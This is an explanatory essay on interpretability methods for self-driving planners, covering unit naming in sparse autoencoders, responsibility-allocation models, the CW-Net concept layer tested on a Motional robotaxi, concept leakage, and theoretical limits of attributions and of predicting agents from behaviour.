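A unit's name usually implies both what activates it and how it affects the car's driving. For example, a "red light" unit should become more active when a light turns red, and raising its value should make the car brake if the planner uses it properly. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) tested both implications on a planner that uses a single front camera, the car's recent motion and a route command (straight, left or right).

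The researchers first edited images to turn green lights red or to add stop signs or pedestrians, and recorded which units changed. Then they directly increased the activation of each of the most responsive units and measured the change in braking. The two results agreed in direction in 61 per cent of cases, compared with about half expected by chance, and their correlation was 0.17. A label based on a unit's response to red lights would therefore be a poor guide to its effect on braking. One possible reason is that a real red light changes many units together, while the experiment changed them one at a time.

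Gagvani and colleagues also grouped units that tended to be active together. The groups matched the route command with 98.3 per cent accuracy, although the grouping did not use the command. But the planner receives the command as an input, so this shows that the autoencoder preserved information the engineers already had.

To measure how much the units depended on the camera, the researchers combined 9,000 images with different commands and past motions. The image alone accounted for 14 per cent of the variation in the units, and its interactions with the other inputs accounted for about another 18 per cent. The remaining two-thirds came from the command and past motion, though these shares partly depend on which combinations the researchers chose.

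In *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked units against labels instead of relying on impressions. They studied three driving world models, which predict how a scene will develop and also plan the car's actions. For each model, they searched for the single unit that best marked out the cars in an image, and did the same for large vehicles, roads and traffic lights. They then calculated an F1 score for each chosen unit on images from other drives. F1 is 1 if a unit is active in exactly the labelled places and 0 if there is no overlap.

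An ordinary sparse autoencoder scored an average of 0.24 across the four kinds of object. The researchers' method, in which a unit can combine up to four directions and spread to neighbouring parts of the image, averaged 0.35. Roads raised that average with a score of 0.67, while the other three kinds averaged about 0.24. Other models generated the labels, so wrong labels may explain some of the mismatch. Still, if the best available "car" unit often misses cars or responds to other things, an investigator can't conclude from its inactivity that the model failed to register a car.

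Tao and colleagues also found that more accurate reconstruction does not guarantee better names. One variant reconstructed the activations slightly less accurately than the ordinary autoencoder but scored 0.34 for locating objects.

In two simulated scenes, changing a single unit prevented a collision with a truck. One change strengthened a unit associated with the backs of cars, and the other deleted a unit associated with roads. The researchers found both changes through exploratory searches on scenes they had selected. The changes were about 10 and 2.5 times as large as the original activations, so they probably put the network in a state that no real scene would produce. It is unclear whether the cars avoided the trucks because of what the units represented or because any disturbance of that size would have changed the cars' paths.

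### How many units people can name

Even reliable names would cover only part of a model. At one minute per unit, an expert would need 450 hours to name the 26,999 active units in the Wayformer study, and would have to start again whenever the model was retrained. Grouping similar units reduces the work but makes the names vaguer. Motzkus and Bernhard consider a complete dictionary of units generally infeasible.

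The usual naming method also covers only part of each unit's behaviour, because it relies on the scenes where the unit is most active. A unit whose ten strongest examples are all left turns might also be weakly active in thousands of scenes with parked vans, and the examples would not show this.

An engineer looking for faults doesn't need a complete dictionary of features, because a single unit can reveal an association worth testing. But an investigator who needs the cause of one crash may find that most of the attribution goes to units no one has named.

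### Building in a variable for responsibility

Researchers can avoid this guesswork by defining a variable before training. Some choose scene concepts that the network must use in its decision. Others have chosen responsibility for traffic settings, which is roughly how much each road user adjusts for the rest.

*Interpretable Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles via Counterfactual Responsibility* (Hsu, Leung and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Nvidia's research group, defines responsibility as how much a road user takes the welfare of others into account. It is estimated by counterfactual reasoning, which compares what happened with what would have happened if the road user had acted differently. Suppose a driver slows down and a cyclist merges safely. If the cyclist would have had to brake hard had the driver kept going, the driver took considerable account of the cyclist's welfare.

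Hsu and colleagues calculate responsibility values from recorded traffic, sort them into levels and tie an internal variable of an existing predictor to those levels. The method distinguishes responsibility for safety from courtesy. They report from a simulation study on nuScenes that the adapted predictor stayed accurate and that the levels could also help people analyse traffic afterwards.

Remy, Chang and Leung (2026), in *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*, use a narrower definition, which is how far each driver departs from what they would like to do in order to keep everyone safe. Their model predicts accelerations by minimising

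Σ γᵢ ‖uᵢ − dᵢ‖² + β Σ ‖uᵢ‖²

subject to a safety rule for every pair of vehicles. Here uᵢ is driver i's acceleration, dᵢ is the acceleration the driver would like, and β is a fixed number that discourages strong acceleration and braking. (A further term allows small breaches of the safety rule, at a cost.) A large γᵢ makes it expensive for driver i to depart from their own wishes, so it means that the driver takes little responsibility.

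Suppose two cars approaching a junction must brake by a total of 3 m/s² to avoid a collision. If γ is 0.8 for the first car and 0.2 for the second, and β is small enough to ignore, the first brakes at 0.6 m/s² and the second at 2.4 m/s². If the γ values were swapped, the first would brake at 2.4 m/s² and the second at 0.6 m/s².

### Learning responsibility without labels

No dataset records γ, so Remy and colleagues infer it from movement. A network takes the vehicles' past positions and outputs a γ for each driver. The formula converts these values into accelerations, and training adjusts the network until the accelerations resemble the recorded ones. The network can output several allocations for one scene, because it is often unclear which of two drivers will give way.

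They first tested this on artificial data with a known answer. Two vehicles approached each other in a corridor. The farther apart the vehicles were, the more likely it was that one would do most of the adjusting, and each was equally likely to be the one that did. The model recovered both possibilities.

The real data were five minutes of traffic filmed by a drone at one junction. Remy and colleagues could not check γ directly, so they measured how well the model forecast the next second of movement. They tried five limits on the values γ could take:

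| Method | Average error | Forecasts more than 1 m off at some point |
|---|---|---|
| Network predicts accelerations directly | 0.140 m | 1.3% |
| γ between 0 and 1, adding up to 1 | 0.178 m | 10.1% |
| γ at least 0 | 0.185 m | 9.8% |
| γ between −1 and 1 | 0.209 m | 8.8% |
| γ at least −β | 0.216 m | 8.7% |
| No limit on γ | 0.221 m | 9.3% |
| Everyone does as they would like | 0.406 m | 49.3% |

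The two responsibility models with the lowest average errors gave every driver the same γ in every scene, so they were useless for explaining who gave way. Most cars in the data were travelling at a nearly constant speed, so a model could have a low average error without distinguishing between drivers.

One of the other versions gave more sensible results in an example with three cars. A blue car was crossing, a red car was waiting for it, and a green car arrived last. The model assigned little responsibility to the blue car and, by the end, more to the green car than to the red one, which fits their order of arrival. This is encouraging, but it is a single example that the researchers judged by intuition.

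### What the responsibility values leave out

γ affects the forecast because the formula uses it to calculate the accelerations, whereas a planner might ignore a written reason. But γ may not measure responsibility. Remy and colleagues assume that every driver would like to travel at 10 metres per second, the highest speed in the scene. If a driver slows down to look for a house number, the model can only treat this as an adjustment for others.

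The formula has the same problem on an empty road, where it gives γ/(γ + β) times the acceleration the driver wants. A driver who holds a steady 6 metres per second therefore gets a γ of zero, which counts as taking a great deal of responsibility although there is nobody to make room for.

The word "responsibility" can also mislead an investigator, because γ describes who tends to adjust, not who ought to. The Control & Trustworthy Robotics Lab at the University of Washington, to which Leung belongs, has presented an earlier version as a tool for the forensic analysis of unsafe driving. If drivers at a junction habitually force cyclists to brake, a model trained on behaviour at that junction would assign most of the responsibility to the cyclists, regardless of traffic law.

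A single value per driver is easy to read, but it covers much less of the behaviour than thousands of units do. The model has no information about road layout or signs and considers at most six vehicles at a time. The network that predicted accelerations directly, which had the same basic design but no responsibility formula, missed by more than a metre about one-seventh as often. The difference roughly indicates how much of the drivers' behaviour the formula could not express.

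## A concept layer tested on a real self-driving car

Engineers can choose named concepts first and make a network use them, instead of naming its internal units after training, as with a sparse autoencoder. MIT's *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* (2026) describes this approach, concept bottleneck modelling, as forcing a model to make its predictions from concepts that people understand. In a self-driving car, the model scores a scene on concepts such as "close to cyclist".

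Eoin Kenny, Julie Shah and colleagues at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional built a concept layer into the planner of a real self-driving car. They call the method the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, and published the results in Nature in September 2026. CW-Net's explanations helped test drivers predict the car's behaviour more accurately, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*.

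### Putting concepts between the network and its choice

The planner gives each of many candidate paths a score and picks the path with the highest one. Most of the network serves to summarise the scene and a path τ as a list of numbers, h(τ). The last layer, w, turns that list into a score:

r(τ) = w(h(τ))

Kenny and colleagues replaced the last layer with two new ones. A concept classifier, g, turns the list into concept scores, and a new scoring layer, f, turns the concept scores into a score for the path:

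c(τ) = g(h(τ))

r′(τ) = f(c(τ))

They froze the rest of the network, so training changed only the two new layers. In outline, training minimises

loss = λ × (error in the concept scores) + (error in copying the original planner's choices)

where λ sets how much the concepts count. For the first part, the researchers used 130 million example scenes, each labelled with several concepts.

Suppose there are only two concepts, and f multiplies "approaching stopped vehicle" by −2 and "close to cyclist" by −3, then adds the results:

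| Path | Approaching stopped vehicle | Close to cyclist | Path score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.9 | 0.1 | −2.1 |
| Stop | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.7 |

The planner stops, and the whole difference of 1.4 between the paths comes from "approaching stopped vehicle".

A high concept score, like an active unit in a sparse autoencoder, is not always the reason for a choice. If "close to cyclist" were 0.95 for both paths, it would be the highest reading but would not affect which path the car chose. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* describes the driver's display as a dashboard of concept activations, so a driver who sees several high readings may still have to guess which one mattered.

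### Three unexpected stops

The researchers installed CW-Net in a Motional robotaxi and tested it on a private track with a safety driver. Momchil Tomov, a Motional engineer and one of the study's senior authors, also mentions drives on public roads around Las Vegas. But The Rundown reports that a person drove the car during the public-road recordings, so those drives did not test the planner's control of the car.

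The planner was an earlier, experimental version. Tomov (2026) writes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that it performed competitively but had notable gaps that CW-Net could help explain. The researchers describe three situations in which the driver misunderstood the planner and the concept display corrected the mistake. In one, the car stopped near parked cars.

In another case, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed that the cone was the cause. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was none. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped. Tomov concludes that the planner had wrongly registered a stopped vehicle because of patterns in its training data, and reports that the explanation helped the team fix the problem.

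Removing the cone was a good counterfactual test of the driver's belief, but it was weaker evidence for the new explanation, because the car would also have kept stopping if something else at that spot, such as a road marking, had caused the stops. A more direct test of the new explanation would be to lower the "approaching stopped vehicle" score inside the network and see whether the car then drove on.

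The false reading could also have come from the new concept classifier. Since the planner acts on the concept scores, a mistake by the classifier can stop the car. An engineer could check this by driving the car past the same spot with the original planner. If the car still stopped, the fault probably predates the concept layer.

In the third and most serious situation, the car consistently stopped when it approached a cyclist, and the driver assumed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account. But the reading for "close to cyclist" was low, and the driver became more cautious. The researchers later found that the planner had been choosing paths that would have hit the cyclist, and that a backup braking system had overridden them.

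MIT News attributes this to a model that was not properly configured to detect the cyclist. The Rundown reports more specifically that the car's perception software had detected the cyclist, but the experimental planner was not set up to receive information about cyclists. Tomov also writes that the car detected the cyclist properly.

An engineer who knew how the planner was set up could have predicted this fault without CW-Net. The display was more useful to the driver, who had seen the car stop safely every time and had no reason to doubt the planner. The display gave the driver grounds for caution before anyone had worked out the cause.

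### Similar driving, many false concept readings

A concept layer could make a planner drive worse by discarding information the planner needs. The researchers compared CW-Net with leading driving algorithms and found a difference in driving performance of less than 1 per cent, according to Tomov.

Even with an average this close, the new scoring layer could have introduced rare, dangerous failures that the original planner did not have, or removed some that it did. The explanation also applies to a car only if the company installs CW-Net in it.

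The concept readings were much less accurate than one might expect from the driving scores. An earlier version of the study reported 23 per cent precision (the share of positive readings that are correct) and 77 per cent recall (the share of real cases that the classifier finds). If these figures applied to "close to cyclist" and the car was close to a cyclist in 100 moments, the classifier would find 77 of them. It would give about 335 positive readings in total, of which about 258 would be false.

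Low precision is common for rare events. If those 100 moments came from a drive of 10,000 moments, the false readings would occur in only 2.6 per cent of the moments without a cyclist nearby. Missing labels would also lower the measured precision, because some correct readings would count as false.

The cone test seems to show that a reading can accurately reflect what the planner has registered even when it is wrong about the road. But when the classifier reports a vehicle that isn't there, the accuracy figures can't show whether the planner registered one or the classifier misread the planner. A single low reading is also ambiguous, because the classifier has 77 per cent recall and so misses almost a quarter of real cases. The driver in the cyclist test had better evidence because the car approached the cyclist repeatedly.

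### What the online studies measured

The earlier version of the study included an online experiment in which 120 people rated how strongly they agreed with a wrong belief about the car's behaviour. Their average agreement was 3.37 with the concept explanations and 5.46 without them. The explanations helped people reject the belief, but the ratings do not measure whether people could predict what the car would do next.

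The studies in Nature did measure prediction. The Rundown reports that one online study had nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. Another tested situational awareness, meaning people's grasp of what is happening around them and what will happen next. It used data from 99 people to compare concept explanations with information about speed and steering. The researchers reported that people predicted the car's behaviour better with concept explanations, including during surprising events.

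The second study is less clear evidence about the planner because a person was driving the car in its public-road recordings. A planner can run in the background while a person drives, proposing paths that the car does not follow. Participants were predicting the planner if the correct answer was its proposed path, but a human driver if the correct answer was the car's recorded movement.

A phrase such as "approaching stopped vehicle" would help in either case, because any careful driver slows down for one. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from information about the scene rather than a better understanding of the planner. The researchers could test this by giving another group accurate descriptions of the scene that had no connection to the planner. If that group predicted the car's behaviour equally well, the concept scores would have added little.

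### Scores that carry more than their names

Tomov calls CW-Net's explanations causally faithful because the planner acts only on the concept scores. This is an advantage over a written reason, which a planner can ignore. But the scoring layer receives the scores without the concepts' names, and a score can carry information that the concept's name does not cover. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem, known as information leakage.

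Suppose a planner only has to decide whether to brake, and should brake for a cyclist only when the next lane is blocked. Its one concept is "close to cyclist":

| Situation | Share of moments | True label | Concept score | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cyclist | 50% | 0 | 0.02 | Drive on |
| Cyclist, next lane free | 25% | 1 | 0.91 | Steer around |
| Cyclist, next lane blocked | 25% | 1 | 0.97 | Brake |

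The driver would read both 0.91 and 0.97 as "close to cyclist", but the scoring layer can use the small difference between them as a signal of whether the next lane is free. The concept's name doesn't cover this, so the explanation "it braked because it was close to a cyclist" would then leave out the reason the car braked instead of steering.

*CBM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for concept models, measures this leakage for a concept i as

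leakage = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; y)/H(y) − I(cᵢ; y)/H(y))

where ĉᵢ is the model's score, cᵢ is the true label and y is the decision. H(y) is the uncertainty about the decision, and I (mutual information) is the part of it that the score or label removes. In the example, the true label removes 38 per cent of the uncertainty about whether to brake, while the score removes all of it. The leakage is therefore 0.62.

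Leakage is likely in CW-Net because its training labels describe scenes, but the planner has to choose between paths in the same scene. If the concept scores only repeated the labels, every path would get the same scores and the planner could not choose. The scores must contain something more, perhaps how close each path would bring the car to the cyclist. That would fit the concept's name well, but training on these labels does not guarantee that the extra information will fit.

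Parisini and colleagues list an incomplete set of concepts and weak training on them among the main causes of leakage. No short list of concepts describes everything that matters in traffic, and CW-Net trains its classifier and scoring layer together, so the classifier can learn to pass on any information that helps with the choice. In a small experiment, Parisini and colleagues trained models to learn two yes-or-no concepts and answer "yes" if either was true. When λ was only 0.01, the scores for the first concept were closer to the final answer than to the concept.

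A model's answers can be accurate even when there is leakage, so checking only the answers may not reveal it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which a model encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young" and uses it to help predict "male".

### Testing for leakage

One test is to retrain the model with the concept labels shuffled between examples, so they no longer match the scenes. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) did this with image classifiers. The accuracy of a model that passes along only yes-or-no concepts fell to about chance, as it should. But another design, LF-CBM, remained almost as accurate as with the true labels, so its accuracy hardly depended on what the concepts meant.

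Researchers could do the same with CW-Net by training a version on shuffled labels. If it drove as well as the original, the near-identical driving scores would not be evidence that the planner uses the "cyclist" and "stopped vehicle" concepts as their names suggest.

Rounding each concept score to 0 or 1 would prevent this kind of leakage if the engineers also trained the classifier and scoring layer separately. In the example above, 0.91 and 0.97 would both become 1. But the planner could no longer use the difference between those scores to choose between braking and steering around the cyclist, so it would drive worse unless the engineers added a concept for the next lane.

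*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary when the concepts are incomplete. Even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions if its concepts leave out something important. Espinosa Zarlenga considers leakage benign if the model remains accurate and still responds properly when a person corrects its concepts. Training can encourage this by also penalising wrong answers the model gives when all its concepts are set to their true values.

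An engineer could set "close to cyclist" to 1 in a recording where the planner failed to register a cyclist, then check whether the planner chose a path that left more room. This would test whether the concept affects the choice in the way its name implies. It would not show whether the score also affects the choice in ways the name doesn't describe, which an investigator needs to know after a crash. The road tests that Tomov and MIT News describe compared concept readings with the car's behaviour, and the cone test also changed the scene, but none of the tests changed the scores directly.

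### An explanation of the planner, not the car

In the cyclist test, the planner's concepts explained the unsafe paths it chose, but the car stopped because a separate system overrode those paths. This contradicts Tomov's statement that "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it." CW-Net could show that something was wrong with the driver's explanation, but not what caused the braking.

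This limitation applies to any car with several systems that can brake. Uber's test car in Tempe had separate rules for emergencies, and Waymo's cars have a layer that checks proposed paths. A driver who sees only the planner's concepts may attribute a stop to the concept with the highest reading when another component caused it. A record of which component ordered each stop would prevent this mistake without a concept layer.

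The explanation also doesn't cover perception. If the perception software misses a cyclist, a planner that relies on its output will probably show a low "close to cyclist" reading. The driver would see the same reading as in Motional's test, although the fault would be in a different component.

### Whether explanations help people to predict machines

Other experiments have had mixed results. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, studied people building a house with a simulated robot in the video game Minecraft. The robot gathered materials and made parts, and the person did the building. The robot followed small decision trees that the researchers had written by hand, so they could show people exactly how it chose its actions.

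In the first experiment, 48 people watched recorded play with no explanation, a short phrase about the robot's current decision, or the full decision tree. Every two minutes, the researchers hid the screen and asked questions, including what the robot would do next or what it would do if the circumstances changed. Both kinds of explanation improved people's understanding of the robot's decisions, but only the full tree significantly improved their predictions.

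In the second experiment, the researchers timed 30 people building the house with the robot. The 13 slower players, classed as novices, finished sooner with the short phrases than without any explanation, but the full tree did not make them faster. The 17 experts took longer with explanations. Paleja and colleagues suggest that reading the explanations took the experts more time than it saved, since the robot probably already behaved much as they expected.

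The groups were small, and the researchers separated experts from novices only after finding two clusters in how fast people built alone, so the difference between the two needs confirmation. Still, a short concept label in a car is more like the phrases than the full tree, and a safety driver is an expert, so understanding the planner better may not make the driver react sooner.

People also liked the explanations more than their building times justified. Across both groups, they considered the robot with the full tree more intelligent than the robot without explanations. In experiments with text and tables of data, *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) similarly found that people's ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them forecast a model's response to an altered input. Passengers' ratings of CW-Net would therefore be a poor substitute for testing how well they predict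 the car's behavior.

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), people could edit a text and see how a model's prediction and explanation changed. They then predicted the model's output on new texts. They did only slightly better than guessing, and explanations did not improve their accuracy, even for a linear model that adds up the weights of words.

Written explanations from language models did better in Hong and Roth (2026), *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*. Participants saw a model's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related one. Seeing the model's explanation as well improved their predictions. It also raised the accuracy of two language models doing the same task, by about 31 percentage points for the weaker one and 15 for the stronger one.

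The type of task may explain part of the difference. If a model's answer to one question includes a fact, people can use that fact to guess its answer to a closely related question. The weights of individual words are probably harder to apply to a new text. Hong and Roth also point out that an explanation can help people predict a model without describing how it reached its answer. Better prediction in the Nature studies is therefore evidence that CW-Net's explanations are useful, but it does not show whether they are faithful.

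### When to show the explanation

According to the CW-Net project page, which The Rundown cites, drivers also needed time to interpret the probabilities, and a display in a production car must not distract them. A car moving at 10 metres per second travels 20 metres while the driver spends two seconds reading. The project page describes CW-Net as a proof of concept, tested in limited situations with one type of planner.

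*What and When to Explain?* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2023) tested the timing of explanations on real roads. Passengers saw what the vehicle had detected, where its attention was directed, or both, either constantly or only in risky situations. Showing what the vehicle had detected improved their sense of safety, trust and situational awareness without adding mental effort, even though it did not explain why the vehicle acted. The paper proposes using an estimate of traffic risk to decide when to show explanations, especially when passengers have too much information.

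*Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) reports that people in that experiment preferred getting explanations in risky situations to seeing them constantly. It also cites one study in which continuous explanations overloaded drivers and another in which drivers preferred to hear the reason just before the car acted. Explanations timed this way suit passengers, but these preferences do not establish that they would help a safety driver better predict the car's next movement.

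*Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) describes explanations designed around what drivers need to know about a situation. These helped drivers assess an automated vehicle's behaviour accurately after an unexpected event, and increased their trust. More trust is desirable only if the vehicle is trustworthy. In Motional's cyclist test, the explanation was useful because it reduced the driver's confidence in the planner.

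That test also exposes a problem with showing explanations only in risky situations. If the display turned on only when the planner's concept scores indicated risk, the low "close to cyclist" score would have kept it off. The perception software had detected the cyclist, so it could have triggered the display instead. Better still, the car could compare the two automatically and sound an alarm when the perception software detects a nearby cyclist but the planner's score stays low. Then the driver would not have to notice a low number on a dashboard while watching the road.

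## What attributions and past behaviour cannot predict: two mathematical results

People often want an explanation to predict what a machine will do in a situation they haven't seen. An engineer with attributions for one scene may want to know how the car would react if the cyclist were two metres closer, and a test driver who has watched the car for months may want to know how it will behave in another city. Two mathematical results limit such predictions, one for attributions and the other for observed behaviour.

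### Complete and linear attributions

The first result comes from Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It applies to attribution methods with two properties:

- **Completeness.** The attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the actual input and its output for a baseline.
- **Linearity.** If one model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.

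Shapley values have both properties. So does integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It moves all the inputs in a straight line from the baseline x′ to their actual values x and averages the gradient along the way:

attribution of input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂F/∂xᵢ between x′ and x

where F is the model. Because of the averaging, an input can get credit even where the output has levelled off and a plain gradient would be zero. Sundararajan and colleagues needed between 20 and 300 gradient calculations per explanation.

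Two attribution methods can both be complete and linear and still disagree. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is 0 for both, and the actual values are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives the first input all the credit, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other seems somewhat subjective.

### Two braking models with the same attribution

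Suppose two models each set how hard a car brakes using a single input, the gap to a cyclist. The baseline gap is 30 metres, and the present gap is 10 metres.

| Gap | Braking, model A | Braking, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m (baseline) | 0 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| 12 m | 4.5 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| 10 m (present) | 5 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
| 8 m | 5.5 m/s² | 4 m/s² |

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 5 at the present gap, so any complete method gives the gap an attribution of 5 in both. But if the cyclist gets two metres closer, model A brakes harder and model B brakes more gently.

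Suppose the engineer has a rule that, given an attribution of 5, predicts with probability q that the car will brake harder at 8 metres. The rule is right about model A with probability q and about model B with probability 1 − q, so its average accuracy across the two models is 50 per cent, the same as tossing a coin. No rule can do better, because any rule receives the same attribution for both models.

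With several inputs, completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions, so the argument also needs linearity. Model B is model A plus a correction that adds 1.5 m/s² at 12 metres, subtracts 1.5 m/s² at 8 metres and changes nothing at 10 or 30 metres. Integrated gradients and Shapley values with the same baseline both give this correction an attribution of zero. If an engineer added the correction to a larger model that also uses the cyclist's speed and the state of the road, every attribution would stay the same, by linearity, but the car would respond differently to a change in the gap.

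Bilodeau and colleagues prove that complete and linear attribution methods can fail in this way, and do no better than random guessing, whenever the class of possible models is moderately rich. Neural networks easily meet this condition. The theorem concerns a single fixed model, unlike Caraker and colleagues' result, which concerns rankings that change when engineers retrain a model.

An attribution of zero can mislead too. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs a model with two inputs whose prediction stays the same only if the first input keeps its value, whatever happens to the second. Yet SHAP gives the first input a score of 0. It does so even in a version whose output can change only at a limited rate, so the result does not depend on sudden jumps in the output.

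### Running the model instead

The attribution of 5 still correctly describes the difference between a gap of 30 metres and a gap of 10, but using it to answer a question about a gap of 8 metres is a mistake.

Bilodeau and colleagues therefore recommend defining the question first and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. To find out whether the car brakes harder at 8 metres, the engineer needs only two runs, one at each gap. Broader questions need more runs. Testing every combination of ten values for each of four inputs takes 10,000 runs, or 20,000 for two scenes. At 10 milliseconds per run, the 20,000 runs take 200 seconds, which is acceptable in a laboratory but not in a moving car.

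Unlike attributions, the runs also let the engineer calculate how confident to be in the prediction. If the car brakes hard enough in all of 20,000 randomly varied scenes, the engineer can be 95 per cent confident that it would fail in fewer than about one in 6,700 scenes of the same kind. This holds only for the range of scenes sampled, and the variations have to be realistic.

The theorem describes the worst case, and nobody would deliberately build model B. A trained network might behave more like model A most of the time, in which case a large attribution for the gap would usually be a correct hint. That may be good enough for an engineer choosing which inputs to investigate, but it is not good enough for deciding that a car is safe near cyclists.

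### What an explanation rules out

A plain gradient would distinguish model A from model B, because it measures the slope at exactly 10 metres. The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, because they aren't complete. But the slope at one point may give no information about the output two metres away.

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) studied this more general problem. They start with all the models a person considers possible and keep those that match the observed output. They then keep only those that would also have produced the same explanation. The explanation is informative if it rules out at least one pattern of outputs on other inputs that was possible before.

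Whether an explanation passes this test depends on what the person already knows about the model:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the person knows that |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any smooth function, even one with a limited slope | The slope is limited and can change only gradually |
| SHAP values | A decision tree of any depth | The tree has a certain maximum depth |
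| An altered input that changes the decision | A decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree has a certain maximum depth |
| The closest input that changes the decision | – | It really is the closest |

In the braking example, the slope of model A at 10 metres is −0.25, so a straight line predicts braking of 5.5 m/s² at 8 metres. If the slope can change by at most β per metre, the error is at most β × 2²/2. With β = 0.05, the braking must be between 5.4 and 5.6 m/s². With β = 0.5, it could be between 4.5 and 6.5 m/s², so the engineer can't tell whether the car would brake harder than at 10 metres. If no limit on the change in slope is known, the engineer can't use the slope at 10 metres to reliably predict the braking at 8 metres.

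The third row of the table matters for counterfactual tests. If an engineer deletes a scooter from a scene and the car drives on, the engineer learns only what the model does in that one edited scene. With the scooter gone, the car might still brake if a parked van stood half a metre further left. A change guarantees something about nearby scenes only if it is the smallest one that alters the decision, because every smaller change must then leave the decision as it was. Günther and colleagues point out that practical search methods aren't guaranteed to find the smallest change.

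Günther and colleagues prove that, for the uninformative cases in the table, any finite number of explanations is still uninformative, because a sufficiently complex model can satisfy each one in a tiny region and behave in any way elsewhere. However, their definition requires certainty, and they leave open whether many explanations could make some models very unlikely without ruling them out.

They still accept local explanations as a heuristic for debugging. In high-risk uses, they want the supplier to state how complex the model is along with the explanation. For a driving network, this would mean proving a limit on how quickly its output can change as its input changes, which is difficult for large networks. Their results cover only tabular data, so they apply more directly to a predictor that works from a list of tracked objects than to one that works from camera images.

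### Predicting an agent from what it has done

A test driver usually has no attributions and can't run the model, and so has only a record of what the agent did and what happened next. The second result, from the Google DeepMind paper *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025), concerns people in this position.

They assume that the agent behaves as if it has a world model, meaning a set of variables with a rule for how each one depends on the others and on hidden influences. They make no claim about what is physically inside the agent. Two further assumptions link this model to the record:

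- The agent chooses whichever decision its model expects to give the best result, and the observer can measure that result on a scale from 0 to 1.
- The model correctly predicts the effect of every decision in the environment where the agent learned. Bellot and colleagues call such an agent "grounded" there.

The observer then wants to predict what the agent will do after a known change to the environment, given that the agent takes the change into account. Bellot and colleagues call the agent weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

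Their main example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments. Blood pressure, which has two possible levels, also affects the outcome. The change is that every patient now takes a second drug, which fixes blood pressure at the level that 40 per cent of patients had before. The table shows how often each treatment works, first in the record and then according to two world models that both fit the record perfectly:

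| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All patients in the record | 40% | 60% |
| Patients in the record who already had the new blood pressure level | 50% | 100% |
| After the change, according to the first model | 20% | 80% |
| After the change, according to the second model | 80% | 40% |

An observer would probably expect the system to choose treatment 1, which did better overall and never failed at the new level. But if the system's behaviour follows the second model, it will choose treatment 0. In that model, once the drug brings the remaining patients to the new level, treatment 0 works for all of them and treatment 1 for none. They can respond differently from the patients who already had that level because the two groups may differ in hidden ways, such as general fitness. This is consistent with the record, which contains no patient whose blood pressure the drug has changed.

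### How wide the bounds are

The record still narrows the range of possible success rates. Let p be the share of cases that already had the new condition, here 0.4, and let a be the share of all cases that had it and ended well under a given decision. After the change, the success rate of that decision in the agent's model must lie between a and a + (1 − p). This range is 0.4 to 1.0 for treatment 1, where a is 0.4, and 0.2 to 0.8 for treatment 0, where a is 0.2.

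The advantage of treatment 1 in the system's model therefore lies between 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 and 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. Since the range includes zero, the observer can't rule out either treatment. Without the record, the range would run from −1 to 1. (The general formula also covers agents that receive further information about each case.)

These bounds are tight. For each bound, some world model consistent with the whole record reaches it, so no analysis of the same data could narrow the range under the same assumptions.

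The same calculation works for a car. Suppose that a car can either pass a pedestrian on a narrow road or wait, and that a city starts requiring pedestrians to wear reflective vests. Until now, most people in vests were road workers, who watch out for traffic. Passing someone in a vest has scored 0.9 on average, and waiting has scored 0.5 because it costs time. The car's model could attribute the high score for passing to the vests, which will now be everywhere, or to the workers' alertness, which won't. The range depends on how common vests were in the record:

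| Share of pedestrians who already wore vests | Advantage of passing in the car's model |
|---|---|
| 40% | −0.44 to 0.76 |
| 90% | 0.26 to 0.46 |

If 90 per cent of pedestrians already wore vests, the observer can rule out waiting. The lower limit is 1.4p − 1, where p is the share who wore vests, so the observer can do this only if p is more than about 71 per cent. Past behaviour is a good guide when the new environment is mostly like the old one, but a poor one when rare conditions become common.

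Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns that something about a variable has changed, but not how, either of any two decisions could look better to it by the maximum amount, whatever it did before. Predictions can be narrower when the agent knows something about the new environment. If the medical system moves to a population in which 90 per cent of patients have the blood pressure level in question, and it receives that figure, the advantage of treatment 1 can't be below about −0.55. This bound is not tight, so the system may be more predictable than this.

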